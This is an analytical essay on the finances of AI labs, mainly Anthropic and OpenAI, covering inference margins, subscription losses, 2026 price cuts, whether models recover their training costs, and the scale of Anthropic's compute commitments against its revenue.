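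In the third quarter, after the introductory months had ended, compute rose to 58% of revenue and Anthropic reported an operating loss. Both changes were in the direction Zitron predicted. But 58% was well below the first quarter's 72%, and without the charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The SpaceX contract could be part of the short-term capacity that Anthropic blamed for its lower margin, since it has a 90-day exit clause. At the full rate, it would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, most of the $5 billion in that category. If the contract is part of that capacity, Zitron and Anthropic are describing the same cost but disagree about whether it is temporary.

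Zitron also suggested that the profit might come from Anthropic booking customers' prepayments as revenue before providing the service. Sacra's figures count against this, because they show that Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of June that it had not yet recognised. Zitron cited The Information's report that inference had cost Anthropic 23% more than planned in 2025. That doesn't imply a loss, because Anthropic had aimed for a 50% gross margin, and a 23% overrun on the planned cost would still leave about 38%.

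Zitron's doubts about Anthropic's revenue rested largely on a March 2026 court filing, in which the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described revenue to date as "exceeding $5 billion". Zitron couldn't reconcile this with the much larger figures the company was giving investors. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of the prospectus written with ChatGPT, lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. These add up to $5.01 billion, so Rao's figure probably covered revenue only through the end of 2025.

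When the prospectus came out, Zitron made a different argument. In *Exit Liquidity* (2026) he wrote that Anthropic would never look better, that it relied on a "stretched definition" of profitability, and that it had timed its share sale deliberately. His main point was that investors would be buying a different company from the one in the second quarter, one with over $430 billion in payments it couldn't cancel. That argument is about whether future revenue can cover those payments, and it could be correct even if Anthropic sells every token at a profit.

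Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document as showing a profitable company, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. He also rejected others' charge that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results. He wrote that 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts to the required standard, and that he expected the figures in the next amendment. The figures appeared there five days later and were weaker than the second quarter's, as Zitron had suggested they would be.

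Zitron's prediction that customers wouldn't pay enough has been less accurate. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, and 79% of it came from customers who paid by usage. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, considers it clear that inference has positive gross margins. He describes companies paying hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for coding agents, but also a lot of shock at the bills. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within months, and its chief operating officer said the gains were not always easy to identify.

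### Flat-rate subscriptions

Zitron's argument is strongest for flat-rate subscriptions. When a new model uses more tokens per task, an API customer pays for the extra tokens, but a subscriber's monthly fee stays the same. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because people used it more than expected.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its coding agent, which subscribers could leave running for hours. It introduced weekly limits on its Pro and Max plans on 28 August 2025. Zitron cites one subscriber on a $200 plan whose usage in one month came to $51,291, according to the tracking site VibeRank. He argues from such cases that individual users cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in compute.

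Usage totals like this normally value tokens at API list prices, which include Anthropic's margin. If the API margin is 60%, serving $51,291 of usage costs about $20,500. On a $200 plan, that is still a loss of about $20,300, but it is only about 40% of the loss calculated at list prices. A heavy user who consumes $2,000 of tokens at list prices costs $800 to serve, so Anthropic loses $600. A light user who consumes $150 costs $60 to serve, so Anthropic makes $140. With only these two types of subscriber, the plan breaks even if about 19% are heavy users.

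The result depends heavily on the API margin, as the table shows for the same two subscribers.

| API margin | Cost of heavy user | Cost of light user | Share of heavy users at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,400 | $105 | 7% |
| 60% | $800 | $60 | 19% |
| 75% | $500 | $38 | 35% |

List prices are a better measure of the loss when capacity is short. If a heavy subscriber uses chips that could have served a paying API customer, Anthropic gives up the full price of those tokens. If it rents short-term capacity instead, it pays more than usual for computing. Both were real possibilities in 2026. At other times, a subscriber who works at night on otherwise idle chips may add almost no cost.

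Usage limits cap the loss on any one subscriber. Evans compares this with mobile phone companies, which responded to rapid growth in data use by selling flat-rate bundles with data caps or slower speeds for heavy users. Anthropic raised its limits for Pro and Max subscribers in May 2026, after the SpaceX deal, and Zitron asked how it could do that while reporting a higher profit. More capacity, faster-growing API sales and the discount could together explain the higher profit, but the higher limits would have made the heaviest subscribers more expensive to serve.

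Anthropic has also moved some heavy use to usage-based billing. According to Sacra, subscribers can pay for use beyond their plan's limits, and the self-service enterprise plan charges $20 per seat each month plus API rates for all usage. A company on that plan can't cause Anthropic a large loss unless API prices are too low.

The figures in Anthropic's prospectus limit how much its remaining flat-rate plans could be losing. In the first nine months of 2026, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion and metered use brought in $26.3 billion, while all compute, including training, cost $18.8 billion. If subscribers had cost twice what they paid, serving them would have taken $13.8 billion, leaving $5 billion for metered use and all training. Anthropic could have lost that much on subscriptions only if it earned an extraordinary margin of more than 81% on metered use. OpenAI has not published the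 figures needed to do the same calculation for ChatGPT.

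## Can inference profits survive falling prices and pay for larger models?

A lab's margin on the tokens it sells is 1 − cost ÷ price, so falling prices don't reduce it if costs fall by the same percentage. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a batch of tokens that costs $4 to serve, a margin of 60%. If the price and the cost both halve, the margin is still 60%. If the price halves but the cost falls by only a fifth, to $3.20, the margin drops to 36%.

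But the lab pays for training in dollars, and its profit on the batch falls from $6 to $3 in the first case and to $1.80 in the second. To have as much left for training, it would have to sell twice as many tokens in the first case and 3.3 times as many in the second.

### What happened to prices in 2026

The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, because labs keep finding cheaper ways to run models and smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. Sevilla and colleagues think algorithmic improvements could make running models many times cheaper each year. The price of the newest and most capable model changes much less, as list prices from 2026 show.

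| Price per million output tokens | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest version | about $6 | $1.20 | −80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version | $15 | $12 | −20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship | – | – | none |
| Claude Opus, from version 4.8 to 5.5 | $25 | $20 | −20% |

OpenAI made its cuts on 30 July, three weeks after introducing the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* lists the new prices and notes that Sol's stayed the same. The Opus price cut came with a new, better version of the model.

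OpenAI said it was passing on savings. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on its developer forum, credits GPT-5.6 with optimising the software it runs on, which lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains compound, the cost per token fell by about 30%. Terra's margin would then have risen slightly despite the price cut, for example from 60% to 65%. Luna's price fell by 80%, so with the same 30% fall in cost, OpenAI would now be selling it at a loss unless its margin had been above 71% before. Luna may have had a very high margin at launch, its costs may have fallen by more than OpenAI announced, or OpenAI may have accepted a thin margin to compete with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios names these models as a source of pressure on both labs.

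OpenAI may have made a larger saving earlier. At the start of July, The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to halve the cost of inference. Hess (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's cost of revenue was 61% of its revenue. If all of that cost was inference, halving it at unchanged prices would have raised the gross margin from 39% to about 69%. Nobody has published a later gross margin that would show how much of the saving OpenAI kept.

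OpenAI also reportedly hid the method from most of its staff, because rivals who learned of it could cut their costs too. A saving can raise a lab's margin while no other lab has it, but once every lab does, competition will probably force them to pass most of it on to customers.

Anthropic has so far charged more than its main rival. 龙 reports that Sol cost half as much as Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most expensive models. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that large customers stay longer because they have built Claude into their systems. By contrast, Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, expects labs to lose the ability to charge a premium as models converge.

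The third quarter gave some support to both. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter at these prices, down from 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. This is evidence that Anthropic can hold its prices while its models are good, but not that it can raise them, and the price of Opus fell.

Kedrosky also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. So the collapse in the price of older abilities hardly affects Anthropic as long as it keeps releasing better models. But it has to keep paying to develop them, and Zitron reasonably argues that training is partly a cost of keeping customers.

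### Can a model earn back its development cost?

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both suggested that the answer is yes. In Sevilla and colleagues' summary of their position, each model brings in enough to cover its own research and development, but the company still loses money because the next model costs so much more. Inference could be profitable without this being true, because a lab could earn a 60% gross margin on every token and still replace each model before it had covered its development costs.

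A company's losses can grow even if every model is profitable. In a hypothetical example, each model costs five times as much to train as the one before and earns twice its training cost the following year, after inference costs.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit from last year's model | 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of training the next model | 1 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
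| Cash flow | −1 | −3 | −15 | +20 |

In year 4 the lab slows down, and the next model costs only 1.2 times as much as the last. Cash flow is positive whenever gross profit on current models exceeds spending on the next ones. Each model here returns twice its training cost, so cash flow is positive if training costs grow by a factor of less than two from one model to the next.

The example also shows the risk, because the newest model is always the largest investment. If the $25 billion model had earned back only $10 billion, the loss would have exceeded all the profit from the earlier models.

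Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. They had no revenue figures for individual models, so they counted all of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference for paying and free users cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. Non-research staff cost roughly $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. Together, these costs used up about $1.7 billion of the remaining $2 billion.

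Deciding how much research spending to attribute to GPT-5 was harder, because the model built on earlier reasoning models and some of OpenAI's experiments failed or fed into other products. The study counts only the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months between the April release of o3, an earlier model, and GPT-5's launch in August. That is more than twice the $2 billion of gross profit. The gap would be wider if the study included work on earlier models, and narrower if it left out research for other products.

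GPT-5's lifespan matters just as much. The study treats it as ending with the release of GPT-5.2, which seems to have had a different underlying model. By that measure GPT-5 lasted four months, but at $0.5 billion of gross profit a month it would have needed ten to earn back $5 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The audited accounts, published after the study, make little difference to this conclusion. The study's inference cost is based on The Information's 33% gross margin. At the audited 43%, gross profit for the period would be about $2.6 billion. But the accounts also show research and development costs of $19.18 billion for the year, compared with $15 billion in the study, so four months would cost about $6.4 billion. With both changes, the shortfall would grow from $3 billion to $3.8 billion.

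Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because research for one model helps with the next and an unprofitable model can still attract customers and investors. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which accumulated $32.5 billion in losses over 14 years before its first profitable year.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue for serving customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that is a gross margin of 85%, which matches the figure in The Information's headline that week. This measure is flattering because it excludes the cloud marketplaces' cut and possibly the cost of free users' inference.

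A further $9.7 billion probably covers all of Anthropic's research and development for the half-year, including salaries. Herrera and Kahn describe it as computing costs for research, but Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.9 billion. The table treats the $9.7 billion as total research and development spending and compares the half-year with OpenAI's audited 2025 figures.

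| $ billion | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 16.3 |
| Gross profit | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Research and development | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| Gross profit left after research | −13.6 | +4.2 |
| Other operating costs | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 0.7 |

Anthropic met the condition with $4.2 billion to spare, which nearly covered its other costs, while OpenAI missed it by a wide margin. The figures cover different periods, though, and OpenAI has grown a lot since its period. According to Tully, Anthropic also had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the half-year. Some of that probably came from interest, which normally counts towards cash flow. Kedrosky points out that the company earned $1.1 billion of interest on money it had raised from investors.

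### OpenAI's spending plan

Both companies plan to spend far more than this. In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, obtained by the *Financial Times*, OpenAI put its compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares this with the target of roughly $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February, though the earlier figure may have covered compute alone. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the five years, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan explains that spending can rise while the burn falls because partners finance much of the construction.

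Under the plan, revenue rises from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. If growth were steady, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the compute bill alone. If total compute spending is fixed, a better margin on inference wouldn't change that, because cheaper inference only frees chips for research, unless OpenAI can use them to sell more.

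Revenue growth matters much more. If revenue still grew 48% a year but reached $175 billion in 2030 instead of $350 billion, the five-year total would be about $460 billion. With the same spending, the cash burn would rise from $278 billion to roughly $575 billion. OpenAI could then cut some of the spending, but the published figures don't show how much of the $856 billion is already under contract.

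### What Anthropic has signed

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference arises because the reports use documents from different dates and count different contracts.

The lowest total comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the Reuters story, and the amounts in it add up:

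- $252.5 billion for cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft
- $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom
- up to $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, which is part of SpaceX
- more than $20 billion for capacity from the chip company AMD

Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The cloud services and the Broadcom leases together make up almost exactly that share.

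The public filing in October included newer deals but gave no overall figure, so journalists calculated their own totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of contracts to an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that the filing's categories overlap and can't simply be added up. Anthropic gave its own total in a November amendment, which Rijo (2026) reports as $895.4 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A further amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

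| Total, $ billion | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | KSL | Six partners in the confidential draft; about 80% payable regardless of use |
| 542–567 | Forlini | Contracts in the October filing plus the estimate for Google's chips |
| 630 | Tully | Seven service and lease contracts; 70% non-cancellable |
| up to 750 | Herrera and Kahn | At least 475 of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
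| about 800 | Mowshowitz | A rounded overall figure, without a breakdown |
| 895.4 | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | The same measure in the 10 November amendment |

The $900.9 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, but not all of it is owed unconditionally. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) finds $276.2 billion of minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. With the Broadcom leases from the earlier draft, the firm commitments total at least $437 billion, close to the $441 billion that Tully calculated from the October filing. So about half of the $900.9 billion is firmly owed, and probably more, since the newer leases may be just as binding. The estimate for Google's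 later chips would be additional, because Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations.

Anthropic's compute payments run to 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, some $160 billion less than it would owe for compute. To keep these payments at 58% of revenue, compute's share in the third quarter, revenue would need to average about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times the third-quarter rate.

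### Growth and slowdown

An average of 2.7 times current revenue is a plausible target for a company that grew 47% in one quarter. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded the computing power it could get, and the third quarter showed how much it costs to buy capacity at short notice. OpenAI argues more broadly in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that when AI gets cheaper, more work becomes worth giving to it, and the added use brings in revenue.

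Amodei has acknowledged the danger of buying too much capacity. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic had to order capacity years before it knew what revenue to expect, and that it planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to at most $105 billion, about 13 times annualised fourth-quarter revenue. Both commitments and revenue have since grown enormously, and the ratio was still about 13 in November 2026. The same ratio is riskier when growth is slowing, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

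A slowdown would hurt Anthropic because its costs are far more fixed than its sales. Herrera and Kahn note that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The $10.8 billion of revenue under contract in June is about 4% of what Anthropic owes the three big cloud companies. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which makes revenue more certain but lowers the price per token.

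Suppose a lab contracts for $60 of compute, half for customers and half for training, and expects revenue of $100. Its inference margin is 70%, and it has $40 left for everything else. If customers buy only half as much as expected, serving them takes $15 of compute, and the margin on the tokens they buy is still 70%. But the lab owes $60 for compute on revenue of $50, so it loses $10 before any other expenses. Cancelling a training run wouldn't save money, because the lab has already promised to pay for the chips. If it counts the idle serving chips as a cost of revenue, its gross margin falls to 40%. If a price war halved prices without increasing use, the lab would also have a 40% margin and a $10 loss.

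Anthropic has some flexibility in its computing commitments. It can cancel Microsoft capacity that arrives late, and it can leave most of its SpaceX contracts, which Forlini now puts at up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. According to Global Data Center Hub, it has also tried to secure buildings before committing to chips. The power contracts are less flexible. Some run for 20 years with no cap on fuel costs, while the Broadcom equipment leases last five years.

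Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover three times the $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the first year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. The $142 billion left after the first year would last roughly 15 months if Anthropic had to pay for compute entirely from savings.
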